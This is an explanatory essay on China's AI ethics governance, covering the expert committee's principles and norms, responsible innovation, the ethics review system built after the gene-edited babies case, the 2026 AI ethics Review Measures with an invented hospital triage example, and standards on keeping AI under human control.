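"Agile governance" may have come through Xue Lan, a public policy scholar. If so, he was probably passing on an international idea, since the World Economic Forum had published a white paper on the subject in 2018.

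Some resemblances appear only in the English translations. In the translation from Zeng's centre, AI remains under "meaningful human control", a phrase from international debates about autonomous weapons, but the Chinese text has only "human control". An English version of the Governance Principles from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), mentions the UN's sustainable development goals, but the Chinese mentions only sustainable development. Comparing only the English texts would therefore suggest more foreign influence than the committee's Chinese wording supports.

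### Which duties became binding

Critics doubted from the start that such lists would change anything. TechNode called the Beijing AI Principles "yet another list of feel-good sentiments" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance. Two years later, MERICS found a large gap between principles and practice. It also noted that Megvii, whose executive Yin Qi sat on the national committee, had set up its own ethics committee, and that one listed member said he had never joined.

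Several of the duties have nevertheless become compulsory, though not always because of these texts. The third of the Ethical Norms tells people to handle personal information according to "lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and good faith". The committee was repeating the words of the Personal Information Protection Law, which China's legislature had passed a month earlier.

The duty to let users opt out has a similar history. Since March 2022, companies that recommend videos or products by algorithm have had to let users switch off the recommendations. The internet regulator published a draft of this rule in August 2021, again about a month before the Norms. Part of the duty to tell users about AI is also binding. Rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, require labels on content that AI has generated or altered, and further labelling rules took effect in September 2025. These rules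 cover what AI produces and do not require companies to disclose every use of AI.

The order is clearer for ethics review. The Norms asked developers to strengthen review when they collect data and design algorithms. In March 2022, the Party and the State Council called for important ethics norms to become laws and regulations, with AI as one of three priority fields. The 2025 draft that Dai discusses required reviewers to examine fairness, transparency, whether a system was controllable and trustworthy, and whether responsibility was traceable. It also required developers to keep logs so that investigators could trace a failure to the stage where it happened and the person responsible. The draft and the Norms use the same four-character phrase for "controllable and trustworthy", so the drafters probably knew the earlier text. The Review Measures followed in 2026.

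The principles also spread to other official documents. A Shenzhen regulation on the AI industry, in force since November 2022, has a chapter on governance principles and measures. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a non-binding diplomatic proposal, repeats almost word for word the first Governance Principle's lines on humanity's common well-being, the security of society and the rights and interests of humankind.

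Most of the duties that became compulsory fall on companies and research institutions. The Norms also forbid officials to misuse their power over AI, but that article did not become a compulsory duty in these rules. MERICS wrote in 2021 that China's emerging data rules restricted companies but let the government use citizens' data for public security almost without limit.

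## Responsible innovation in China and the ethics system built after the gene-edited babies

Chinese officials introduced compulsory ethics review for AI by extending a system designed mainly for hospitals and biology laboratories. They had begun to rebuild that system after a scientist in Shenzhen announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. By then Chinese philosophers had been writing about responsible innovation for eight years. Officials put that phrase into the new rules but gave the public a much smaller role than the European approach does.

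### From Dutch conferences to the five-year plan

Zhu Qin, who surveyed Chinese engineering ethics for English-speaking readers, also helped introduce responsible innovation to China. In 2022 the philosopher Liu Zhanxiong told Xu, in *Responsible Innovation in China*, that the first Chinese papers on the subject appeared in 2010, written by Zhao Yinghuan and by Wang Qian and Zhu. Dutch scholars were important from the start. Zhao published a paper on responsible innovation in the Netherlands in 2011, and Liu credits much of the idea's spread to conferences that five Chinese technical universities held with three Dutch ones. The Society for Philosophy and Technology also held its international conference in Shenyang in 2015.

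The European Union paid for some of this contact. For one EU project, Ming, Douglas and colleagues at the University of Twente reported on China in *Ethics Assessment in Different Countries* (2015). Philip Brey, a member of that team, later edited a Chinese book on responsible innovation with Wang Qian. Another project held a workshop in Beijing in February 2017 for policymakers, funders, researchers and companies. According to OsloMet's *Chinese workshop on Responsibility in Science, Technology and Innovation* (2017), participants discussed how to divide responsibility among the government, institutions and individual researchers. Participants from traditional industries saw responsible innovation as a product of richer societies but thought China needed it.

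Responsible innovation entered national policy in 2016, in the science and technology plan for the thirteenth five-year period. The plan gave almost no detail on how to put the idea into practice. Academic work grew faster than practice. Liu counted nearly 150 Chinese papers and 12 nationally funded projects on the subject by 2022, but he said most scientists knew little about it or had never heard of it.

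Some philosophers looked for responsible innovation in projects that did not use the term. *Taking Responsible Innovation to China* examines how the port of Dalian built an emergency containment pool, and concludes that the port practised "latent" responsible innovation. The case suggests that companies can be careful without a European theory, but if every well-managed project counts as responsible innovation, no one has to do anything new to qualify.

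*Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation*, a set of slides from 2019 by Chen, Wang and Chen, starts from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to change once the effects are clear. Their answer combines the old Chinese idea that morality should steer technique (*yi dao yu shu*, 以道驭术) with responsible innovation as a "framework" for action. The three worked at Northeastern University, whose philosophers had earlier concentrated on how to produce innovation.

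### Responsibility with less participation

Public participation was the part of responsible innovation that changed most when China adopted the idea. *RRI in China and South Africa*, a comparison named after the European abbreviation for "responsible research and innovation", found that China strongly emphasised science popularisation and the social responsibility of researchers. Popularisation means that experts explain science to the public, while participation also lets the public tell experts what it wants, and the experts may have to change their plans. Liu hopes that popularisation will prepare people for participation. This is possible, but a public lecture on gene editing doesn't give the audience any say in whether the research goes ahead.

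Responsibility also came to mean something different in China. Liu says that in Chinese culture, doing one's own job well already counts as being responsible, and that innovation is itself a responsibility. Rudyak (2025) is more critical. In *Responsible Research*, she argues that official guidelines make responsible research serve self-reliance and China's rise as a scientific power, and that they put national goals ahead of academic freedom.

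The best evidence of how people outside universities understand the term "responsible innovation" comes from Changsha County in Hunan province. *Framings of innovation, responsibility, and responsible innovation in China* (Li, Owen and Shaw, 2023) describes how Li Fujia, who comes from the area, lived in a high-tech company's dormitory for two months. Li interviewed ten of the company's employees and 13 representatives of other local businesses, asking about innovation and responsibility before introducing the combined term. None had encountered the European concept.

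Most took responsible innovation to mean social responsibility, such as saving energy, protecting employees and obeying the law. Some also regarded a failed innovation as irresponsible because it wasted money and time. They considered risks and purposes, and often used the example of nuclear power, which they thought was responsible when used for electricity and irresponsible when used for weapons. But they rarely questioned whether a company had to innovate, and they expected the state to lead. "Only when the government takes the lead, companies will then follow", one owner said.

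The local setting probably influenced these answers. The county's labour union, a government department, had run a campaign for corporate social responsibility since 2011, awarding certificates and cash to the best companies. It also gave the researchers access to the businesses. Li and colleagues warn against generalising from one case. Even so, the interviews suggest that when people encounter a term without its theory, they attach it to whatever they already call responsible. An earlier version of the research, Li's *Framings of Responsible Innovation in a Chinese Grassroots Context* (2019), appeared in the book that Wang Qian and Brey edited, so Chinese specialists had some warning of this.

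### Wong's dilemma

In *Responsible innovation for decent nonliberal peoples* (Wong, 2016), Pak-Hang Wong asks whether responsible innovation has to be liberal. He considers societies that John Rawls called "decent". These societies are not liberal democracies, but they are not aggressive, they protect basic human rights, they consult their members, and their law follows a shared idea of justice.

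If responsible innovation requires liberal democratic values, then decent nonliberal societies either cannot innovate responsibly or must adopt liberal values to do so. Wong finds the first conclusion implausible, because a society that respects basic rights and listens to its members can care whether a new technology is safe and desirable. The second is also a problem, because a society's values change slowly. Waiting for them to change would leave present technologies without guidance, and imposing liberal values from outside would be a kind of imperialism. A research funder could impose them without force by giving grants only to teams that follow procedures based on liberal values.

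The dilemma matters only if people hold the assumption behind it. Wong finds a strong form of the assumption in the work of René von Schomberg, who takes the goals of innovation from the European Union's treaty and charter of rights. Richard Owen, a co-author of the Changsha study, and his colleagues leave the goals open and prescribe only a process. But they justify that process by saying it makes decisions about science more democratic, so Wong attributes a moderate form of the assumption to them.

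Wong looks for other foundations. One is *minben* (民本), "the people as the basis", a Confucian idea that a government's legitimacy depends on how well it looks after the people. A government that takes this seriously has a reason to hold public dialogues, since it has to know what people need. But the public's role remains advisory, because the government relates to the people much as a parent does to a child, and makes the final decision according to its own view of the good.

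*Minben* and the approach of Owen and his colleagues differ in practice over who may reconsider what a technology is for. For example, a city might want to put AI cameras in its care homes to detect falls, while the residents say they would rather have more nurses. Under *minben*, officials should listen and might learn that the cameras make people feel watched, but they could still decide that cameras are best. Under the approach of Owen and his colleagues, what the residents say should be able to change the project's purpose as well as where the cameras go.

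Defenders of the European approach can reply that it depends more on deliberation than on liberalism. People can reason together about cameras without first agreeing that individuals are the best judges of their own lives. This makes the dilemma less severe, but it doesn't settle who decides when people still disagree after deliberating. Much public consultation in Europe is also only advisory, so the contrast with China is easy to exaggerate.

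Chinese scholars are divided about adopting the European concept of responsible innovation. Wang and Long's review of the Chinese literature found both a fear that adopting it whole could lead to cultural imperialism and a hope that it would improve ethical governance. The philosopher Wang Xiaowei warned in 2017 that careless use of the model could confuse people's values or quietly replace them. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) regard top-down management as only partly compatible with the approach and want to pay more attention to the needs of individuals, which moves towards the liberal side of Wong's argument.

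Wong's argument is strongest against the idea that only liberal democracies can innovate responsibly. It does less to show whether China's present arrangements are good enough. The dilemma applies only to decent societies, where Rawls required officials to hear dissent and answer it. Wong does not argue that China meets this standard. He reports that public participation there mostly means officials collecting opinions on subjects they have approved, and he admits that accepting other foundations raises the problem of relativism. If each society may define responsibility by its own values, critics need some other ground for calling a particular version inadequate. *Minben* provides at least one, because a government that refuses to hear about a harm cannot claim to be looking after the people who suffer it.

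### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist who had worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. He used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the girls faced the unknown risks of editing for little medical benefit. A third baby with edited genes was born in 2019.

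Chinese life scientists had faced a milder version of the problem before. In 2015 a team in Guangzhou published the first paper on editing human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Later that year the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped convene an international summit on gene editing in Washington. Zhang et al. (2023) call China's participation a turning point, after which scientists thought rules could protect them as well as restrict them.

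When He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos for reproduction, Chinese health ministry standards had forbidden clinics to do so since 2003, but enforcement was weak. He presented an ethics approval in the name of a Shenzhen hospital, and investigators later found that the approval was forged. He also arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive volunteers, whom the rules excluded from fertility treatment. His university said he was on leave and that it had known nothing about the work. In an open letter, 122 Chinese scientists wrote that the ethics review existed in name only.

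No one outside the project had to check that the hospital committee's approval was real, so a stricter committee would not have stopped someone who forged it. The penalties were also weak. The 2003 standards did not make gene editing a crime, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Soon after his release in 2022, He Jiankui began advertising a new gene therapy. In March 2023, a group of Chinese bioethicists, legal scholars and scientists condemned him and urged the authorities to be more accountable in their oversight, according to *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, an article by Zhang and colleagues in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They also protested against the censorship and secrecy around his sentencing. The group treated openness as part of good regulation,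 which is close to what advocates of responsible innovation mean by including the public.

### A national system that includes AI

In response, a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping approved a plan in July 2019 for a national science and technology ethics commission to coordinate ethics policy across ministries. The legislature then made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

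The ethics commission set up three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and AI. The He affair did not require an AI subcommittee, but the science ministry, which ran the commission's secretariat, was also responsible for the expert committee that had just issued the Governance Principles. Combining the two ethics projects was probably both convenient and sensible.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*. As a policy directive, the Opinions instruct government bodies and guide later rules but set no fines. They name five requirements: ethics first, compliance with law, agile governance, attention to national conditions, and open cooperation. "Ethics first" (*lunli xianxing*, 伦理先行) means considering ethics from the beginning of research to prevent harm.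 The explanation of this requirement ends with the goal of achieving responsible innovation, so Liu was right to tell Xu that the idea had entered the directive.

Under the principle of openness and transparency, the Opinions also encourage "reasonable" participation by stakeholders and the public, but they don't define "reasonable" or explain what should happen if the public objects. They state more firmly that institutions working in life sciences, medicine or AI should set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

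China's science ministry and nine other bodies set out a procedure for ethics review in the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Article 1 lists promoting responsible innovation among the measures' purposes. An ethics review committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, experts in ethics or law, and people from outside the institution. The committee reviews a project before it starts and continues to check it while it runs, in most cases at least once a year.

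Two other requirements address the weakness that He Jiankui exploited. Institutions have to register their ethics committees on a national platform, so that officials can see which committees exist. For seven listed kinds of high-risk work, the authorities must also arrange an expert re-review by an outside panel, in addition to approval by the institution's own committee. The list includes research that alters the genes of human embryos. Three entries concern AI, including highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk. A researcher could still lie about what a project involves, but a forged form from one hospital would no longer be enough to get listed work approved.

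The medical model fits AI imperfectly. A drug trial has a starting date and volunteers who can refuse to take part. A company may update an AI model every few weeks after release, and the model can affect people who never agreed to its use, such as job applicants it rejects. The 2023 measures partly allow for this. They cover work without human subjects if it could endanger health, public order or the environment, and they require reviewers to check whether algorithms are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The 2026 Review Measures adapted the procedure to AI.

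The Fudan report on superintelligence applies the same idea to the design of AI systems. Yang and colleagues want developers to ask at that stage whether the system's purpose is legitimate, who is responsible for it and whether the task needs AI at all. The last question is the most demanding because an honest answer can end a project before a review committee sees it. They also warn that checks throughout a system's life can turn into compliance on paper, with assessment reports and checklists that don't address the deeper problems. The forged approval in Shenzhen was an extreme case of trust in paperwork, and a more ordinary case would be a genuine form that nobody has thought about.

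### Wang Guoyu's three stages

In 2023, Wang Guoyu, a philosopher at Fudan University, offered a way to judge such a system by distinguishing three stages in the governance of science and technology ethics. In the first, people govern the ethical problems that a technology causes. In the second, they use ethics as a tool of governance. In the third, they make governance itself ethical.

Software that predicts which families may neglect their children illustrates the difference between the stages. At the first stage, officials might respond to complaints that the software wrongly flags poor families. At the second, they might require an ethics committee to approve any such software before a city uses it. The third stage concerns the officials' own conduct, including whether they tell families about the software, let them challenge decisions and admit mistakes. An approved system could still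 fail at this stage if the city kept its use secret.

Most of China's ethics system belongs to Wang's first two stages. The ban on implanting edited embryos deals with a particular problem, and the review committees use ethics to steer research. The scholars who protested against secrecy in March 2023 were asking for something closer to the third stage. Making officials' duties under the 2021 Ethical Norms as binding as those of companies would also move the system closer to that stage. Public participation matters most at Wang's last stage, since people outside government are often the first to notice when officials break their own standards.

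### The ethics society of 2026

The Opinions of 2022 also called for a national ethics society to strengthen academic support for governance. The society was established more than four years later, on 27 November 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). Its first president is Mei Hong, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences who once led the China Computer Federation.

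Mei said that the society would work on ethics norms and standards, give professional advice, promote education, training and academic integrity, and cooperate with colleagues abroad. He described it as a bridge between the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities and social sciences, and wants it to develop a body of knowledge and practice "rooted in China and open to the world". Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called it a new platform for connecting academic research with governance. The society could give philosophers a more regular role in writing rules than occasional expert panels do, although it can only advise and cannot stop a project. Xinhua did not list consulting the public among its tasks.

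## The 2026 rules on ethics review of AI

Ten government departments issued the Review Measures, a text of 37 articles and an annex, on 20 March 2026. The Measures took effect the same day, two weeks before the industry ministry announced them.

### Which projects need a review, and from whom

The Measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They cover software that ranks job applicants, but probably not software that sorts bolts in a factory. The project leader has to apply for the review, and so is the first to judge whether the project is risky enough to need one. If the leader wrongly decides that the project is harmless, the reviewers may never hear of it.

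The Measures deal mainly with people who build AI. They do not clearly apply to an employer that only buys finished hiring software, even though the employer's old records may be the source of the bias.

Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI are responsible for reviewing their own projects. They must set up an AI ethics committee in line with the 2023 measures, give it staff, an office and money, and protect its independence. Its members must include specialists in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law.

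An institution that has no committee, or whose committee lacks the necessary skills, can hire an ethics review and service centre. Developers who belong to no institution must use one. Provincial authorities and ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project, but this article does not prohibit it from advising a company on an application and then reviewing that application.

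### From application to appeal

An application has three parts. The first is a plan that covers the project's purpose, staff and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who will use it. The second assesses the ethical risks of the expected uses and explains how the team will monitor them and respond to an emergency. The third is a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

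Reviewers then examine six things:

- Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness and justice: how the team chose its training data and designed the system, and how it prevents bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". A delivery app that keeps shortening couriers' deadlines because they manage to meet them would be an example of the last.
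- Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system can cope with unusual conditions and interference, and whether its users can direct it and step in.
- Transparency and explainability: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks, and uses effective methods to make its results easier to explain.
- Traceable responsibility: whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms, models and systems to follow a problem through every stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
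- Privacy: whether the team protects personal data when it collects, stores and uses them.

The rules set no passing standard for any of the six. Jiang Xiaojuan, who welcomed the new ethics society in November 2026, complained at its first annual meeting that ethical claims are hard to apply because they have principles but no concrete measures (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

At least five committee members must attend a review meeting, and they must come from the different specialisms. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. The committee has 30 days from accepting an application to approve it, reject it or send it back for revision and a second review, but can extend this limit in complicated cases. The unofficial English translation by Geopolitechs misleadingly calls the last option "approval after modification". In the Chinese text, a project sent back for revision is not yet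 approved.

Applicants who disagree with a committee's decision have three working days to appeal to the same committee. If it finds their reasons sufficient, it must decide again within seven working days. The article gives no right of appeal to the people a system might harm.

Two committee members can conduct a simplified review if a project is no riskier than everyday life, or if the team is making a small change that does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. If either member has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting. This procedure could make it manageable to review frequent software updates, if teams are honest about which changes are small.

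After approval, the committee normally reviews a project again at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. In an emergency such as an epidemic, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-review, the committee has 36 hours, presumably to leave the other 36 for the outside panel.

### Expert re-review and the Article 26 exemption

The annex lists three kinds of AI development that need expert re-review. The first is the development of systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health. A brain implant that adjusts a patient's mood would clearly qualify, but a companion chatbot might not, because its user talks to the machine without merging with it, and separate rules cover human-like AI services.

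The second kind is algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, such as software that selects news for millions of phones. Here the authorities are concerned about political risks as well as harm to users. The introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the American research centre CSET's translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as partly a check that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

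The third kind is highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk, for example a self-driving bus.

An institution applies for re-review after its own committee has passed the project. State companies under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. Other institutions apply to the province. A panel has 30 days to examine whether the committee's opinion was reasonable and followed the rules, and the committee must base its final decision on the panel's conclusion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

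Article 26 lets a project skip the panel if the state already requires registration, filing or a licence, as in fields such as deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and if ethics is already a condition of approval or part of the supervision. In its official explanation of the Measures, the industry ministry's science and technology department (2026) presents this as a way to lighten companies' compliance burden.

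The exemption could remove much of the second kind of listed work. China's internet regulator already requires filings from public recommendation and generative AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise society, and the list describes the second kind in almost the same way. The exemption removes much less of the other two kinds, since brain implants and self-driving buses are not in the fields that Article 26 names. However, the article introduces those fields with "such as", so others might also qualify, and it does not specify who decides whether an existing licence really tests ethics.

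Exempt projects still need approval from their own committee and, on a literal reading of the rules, follow-up every six months, because that duty applies to all listed work. They lose an outside check during development, since companies normally file an algorithm around the time they launch the service. According to Geopolitechs, companies also have to submit proof of ethics review when they file. If the regulator accepts that proof without examining the review itself, it will be relying on the company's committee instead of checking it.

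### An illustration: triage in an emergency department

The following case is invented. A provincial hospital and a software company are developing a system for the emergency department. Patients enter their symptoms at a terminal, and sensors measure their pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. The software assigns each patient one of four urgency levels and reorders the queue automatically, but a nurse can override it.

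The project leader applies to the hospital's ethics committee. Her plan explains that the software learned from 400,000 past visits and describes the tests. Her risk assessment covers patients whom the software ranks too low, and under her emergency plan, nurses run the queue on paper if the network fails.

Five committee members meet. In a test on 2,000 old cases, the software recognised 184 of the 200 true emergencies, or 92%. One member asks for the results by age. The software recognised 144 of the 150 emergencies among patients under 75 (96%), but only 40 of the 50 among older patients (80%). Older people are more likely to have a heart attack without chest pain, and the software had learned to look for chest pain.

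The Measures require the committee to consider fairness but don't specify how large a gap is acceptable. The members decide that 80% is too low and send the application back. The team adds a rule that a nurse must examine every patient over 75 who is breathless or confused. In the new test, the system catches 47 of the 50 emergencies among older patients, or 94%, and the committee approves the application.

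Because the system acts with little human involvement and its mistakes could kill patients, the hospital then applies to the province for expert re-review. The panel points out that the committee never asked whether a nurse alone at night would have time to override the software. The hospital puts a second nurse on the night shift, and the committee gives its final approval. The two committee reviews and the panel's review can each take up to 30 days, so the process could take three months, plus time for revisions.

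Four months later, the company retrains the software on new data. The project leader must report any change in the risks. A major change would require a new review and a new panel, while two members could approve a minor change. Either way, the hospital has a follow-up review within six months of the approval.

Suppose a patient waits three hours with a blood clot in her lung and nearly dies. The logs show that a faulty sensor reported a normal oxygen level, that the software gave her the third level of urgency and that nobody overrode it. Investigators can trace the failure to the sensor and find out who maintained it. They also learn, though not from the logs, that the hospital had gone back to one night nurse to save money. Li Bocong would count the manager who made that decision among those responsible. The logs required by the Measures cover data, algorithms, models and systems, so they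 would not include that decision.

The hospital could also have avoided the panel by redesigning the system to give advice only, with a nurse confirming every ranking. This would be safer if the nurse checked each ranking before confirming it. With 60 people waiting, she might confirm whatever appeared on the screen, and the software would in practice decide as much as before. The Measures do not define "highly autonomous", so a hospital has some freedom to describe its system in a way that avoids re-review.

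The committee in this example includes no patients. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, warns that the design of rules and oversight for medical AI structurally excludes older people and others who struggle with digital technology. The warning appears in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* ("AI and Ethics", 2026), a collection of specialists' views for a Chinese science newspaper. Some related technologies have more detailed rules. According to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), guidelines released in August cover imaging research from algorithm development to clinical use. They would help a committee judge software that reads scans, but not software that ranks patients by their symptoms.

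### What changed after the August 2025 draft

Eleven bodies signed the draft, and ten issued the final text. The procedure, its time limits and the three kinds of work that need re-review stayed almost the same. Several smaller changes affect who is responsible for what.

| Subject | Draft of August 2025 | Final text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | Required of institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" | Required on the terms of the 2023 measures |
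| Risks that applicants assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected uses |
| What reviewers examine | Five headings | Six, with privacy added and well-being moved to the front |
| Purpose of logs | To identify the stage that failed and the responsible party | To make every stage traceable |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-reviewing the same project | May not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |

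Some of these changes make the rules stricter. Under the draft, a company could have argued that it lacked the prerequisites for a committee. The ban on double work by service centres removes a conflict of interest.

The loss of "misuse and abuse" is a step backwards. A team might develop a voice-cloning program for patients who have lost their speech. Its expected use is good, but a criminal could use it to imitate someone's daughter on the telephone and ask for money. A careful committee can still raise this risk under well-being, but the applicant no longer has an explicit duty to consider it first.

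The departments also removed "strengthening accountability" and respect for intellectual property from the principles in Article 3. Traceable responsibility is still one of the six headings, so this may only be an editorial change. But the draft stated more plainly that someone should be able to find out who was at fault.

### The pilot programme

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a trial of the new system in several cities. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says the trial would start in provinces and other regions that already had national pilot zones for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province nominated one or two cities, and the trial ran from 1 June to 30 November. Its targets included at least three expert re-reviews, more than five standards and a database of cases involving ethical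 risk.

The database could be the most useful product, because a committee deciding whether 80% is good enough could see what other committees decided about similar systems. The Measures do not themselves require committees to publish their decisions, so without the database each committee would have to judge on its own.

The only official progress report so far came on 26 August, when the vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that the ministry was organising ethics review and services in several cities, according to Chengdu Business Daily (2026). The newspaper's account of his remarks includes no figures for reviews, rejections or revised projects. The cities were to submit summary reports after the trial ended, and the ministry does not appear to have published any results by early December.

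When results appear, the system will be easier to judge if they show how many projects changed because of a review and how often a panel disagreed with an institution's own committee. The number of completed reviews will not be enough, because the ministry promised successful regions publicity and preferential funding, which gives cities a reason to set up centres and process applications quickly.

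### Can an institution review itself?

The main strength of the Measures is that a committee can question a system's purpose and data before the team builds it, when changes are still easy to make. In the triage example, the hospital found the problem with older patients in a test on past records, before any patient was at risk. The logs are a second strength, because they make it harder for a supplier, a hospital and a nurse to blame one another.

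The hospital or company running a project appoints the ethics committee, pays for it and usually wants the project to succeed. Geopolitechs describes the arrangement as self-review by institutions, with expert review for high-risk cases, and argues that it places ethics inside organisations while the state keeps the final say. Self-review has practical advantages, since officials could not examine every AI project in China and insiders know things about a system that a visiting inspector would miss. But a committee member employed by the company may find it hard to vote against a product it has already promised to customers. The duty to protect the committee's independence is right in principle, but the Measures do not explain how to fulfil it.

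Ethics boards in other countries have a similar weakness. In the United States, an institutional review board, which approves research on people, must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution, but the institution still appoints them. It can also pay a commercial board, which may want to please its customers. Chinese service centres could face the same pressure, although the authorities supervise them.

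The larger difference is what the reviewers consider. American federal rules protect people who take part in studies, mostly studies that the government funds or that regulators use to approve medical products. Under the main rule, boards should also not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results as risks of the research. A company that trains hiring software with its own money, without experimenting on anyone, will usually need no board's approval. Under the Review Measures, a committee should consider the applicants whom such software might reject. The Chinese system therefore covers more of the harm that AI can do, but a broad duty is easier to satisfy with general statements.

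This is one way review can become paperwork. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou whom Zhang interviewed, finds that Chinese committees vary widely in competence, and insists that researchers carry out what a committee approved and not just comply on paper. Under Article 18, institutions that work together may accept each other's review results, but Liu warns that this "mutual recognition" must not mean "no review". In the triage case, the hospital could have relied on the software company's own committee, which might never have asked about elderly patients.

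Others hope that technology will help. The Measures encourage the development of tools for ethics review. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry specialist who wants companies and universities to build "hard tech" for AI ethics, such as methods for explaining a system's decisions. In July 2026 Wang Guoyu, the Fudan philosopher who distinguished three stages of ethics governance, presented version 2.0 of Yijian, an AI system that helps review medical AI. CCTV News (2026) reported that she hoped it would support developing countries. Such a tool could remind an inexperienced committee to ask for results broken down by age, but it could also help an applicant write answers that satisfy a committee without changing the product.

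Penalties are another weak point, because the Measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and to other rules. The first three laws suit a hospital that leaks patients' records much better than one that skips an ethics review and gives elderly patients the lowest priority. The law on scientific progress is more relevant because it covers breaches of research ethics, but its sanctions are mainly designed for researchers who depend on public money.

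Institutions and authorities must also provide a way to report violations. This gives an engineer recourse if her manager overrules her, which the Ethical Norms of 2021 did not do. The article does not protect her from dismissal for making a report.

### Where the wording came from

The departments named their sources in Article 1: the law on scientific progress, the 2022 Opinions, the 2023 measures and other regulations. They mentioned no philosopher, engineer or foreign text.

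The 2026 rules share wording with two earlier Chinese documents, the 2023 measures and the Ethical Norms. Article 3 lists seven principles. The first five, from improving human well-being to openness and transparency, repeat the 2023 measures word for word and in the same order. The last two, on privacy and on controllable and trustworthy AI, repeat the third and fourth headings of the Norms. Article 1 also lists "fairness, justice, harmony, safety" in the same order as the first article of the Norms. Chance is unlikely to explain such a close match, so the drafters almost certainly used the Norms. Some phrases in the Norms, which came from the expert committee on which Zeng Yi sat, thus moved from guidance into rules that institutions must obey.

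There is less evidence about which people influenced the Measures. The Measures name no individual drafters, and Wang Guoyu presented Yijian after they were released. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the bodies behind the draft, so scientists may have been able to influence it. Foreign ideas could also have reached the drafters. In April 2025, four months before the draft, the China Center for Information Industry Development (2025), a research institute linked to the industry ministry, published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* ("Research on AI Ethics Risks and Governance"), which examines how the European Union, the United States and international organisations deal with AI ethics. It sorts the risks into five types: violations of rights, discrimination, harm to society, unclear responsibility and loss of control. Most of these correspond to something that reviewers now examine, but they are common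 concerns that the drafters could have found elsewhere.

Article 1 keeps "responsible innovation" among the rules' purposes, and this term has the clearest connection to philosophers. The public still has a small part in it. Article 7 encourages public participation, but as part of publicity and education meant to improve people's understanding of ethics.

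## Technical standards and the rule on human-like AI services

The Review Measures do not specify how to test whether a system is controllable. Standards committees write such tests, but they took up ethics fairly late. A 2020 government guide, translated by CSET, called for preparatory work on more than 20 key standards by 2021, with ethics among the subjects.

Engineers can test for "human control" only once it has been turned into specific requirements. For a delivery robot, these might be that it stops within a second when someone presses a red button, and that the button still works if the network fails. Before engineers can run such tests, someone has to identify the risk and decide who must build the button. Standard-setters did much of this work in three documents between 2021 and 2025.

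### Human control in three documents

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued its guide to preventing ethical risks in AI on 5 January 2021. The guide has five risk categories: loss of control, harm to society through misuse, violation of people's rights, discrimination, and unclear responsibility. Loss of control means a system acts in ways its makers did not plan, do not understand or cannot direct. The category does not require superintelligence, since a warehouse robot that ignores its stop signal would count.

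According to SESEC, the guide sets separate duties concerning control for those who research, design and manufacture, deploy, and use AI. Researchers should be cautious about AI that can copy or improve itself. Manufacturers should build in a way for a person to intervene in an emergency. Organisations that deploy AI should give users an easy way to refuse, interrupt or stop it, and where possible offer an alternative that doesn't use AI. If nobody can explain a system, these organisations should use it only as an aid when making important decisions in fields such as health and finance.

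The expert committee's Ethical Norms contain similar rights to refuse AI and stop it, but they appeared eight months after the guide, so the committee may have taken this idea from TC260. TC260 had repeated most of the headings of the 2019 Governance Principles, so each body probably influenced the other. The guide is a "practice guide", which ranks below even a voluntary national standard, and it carries no penalties.

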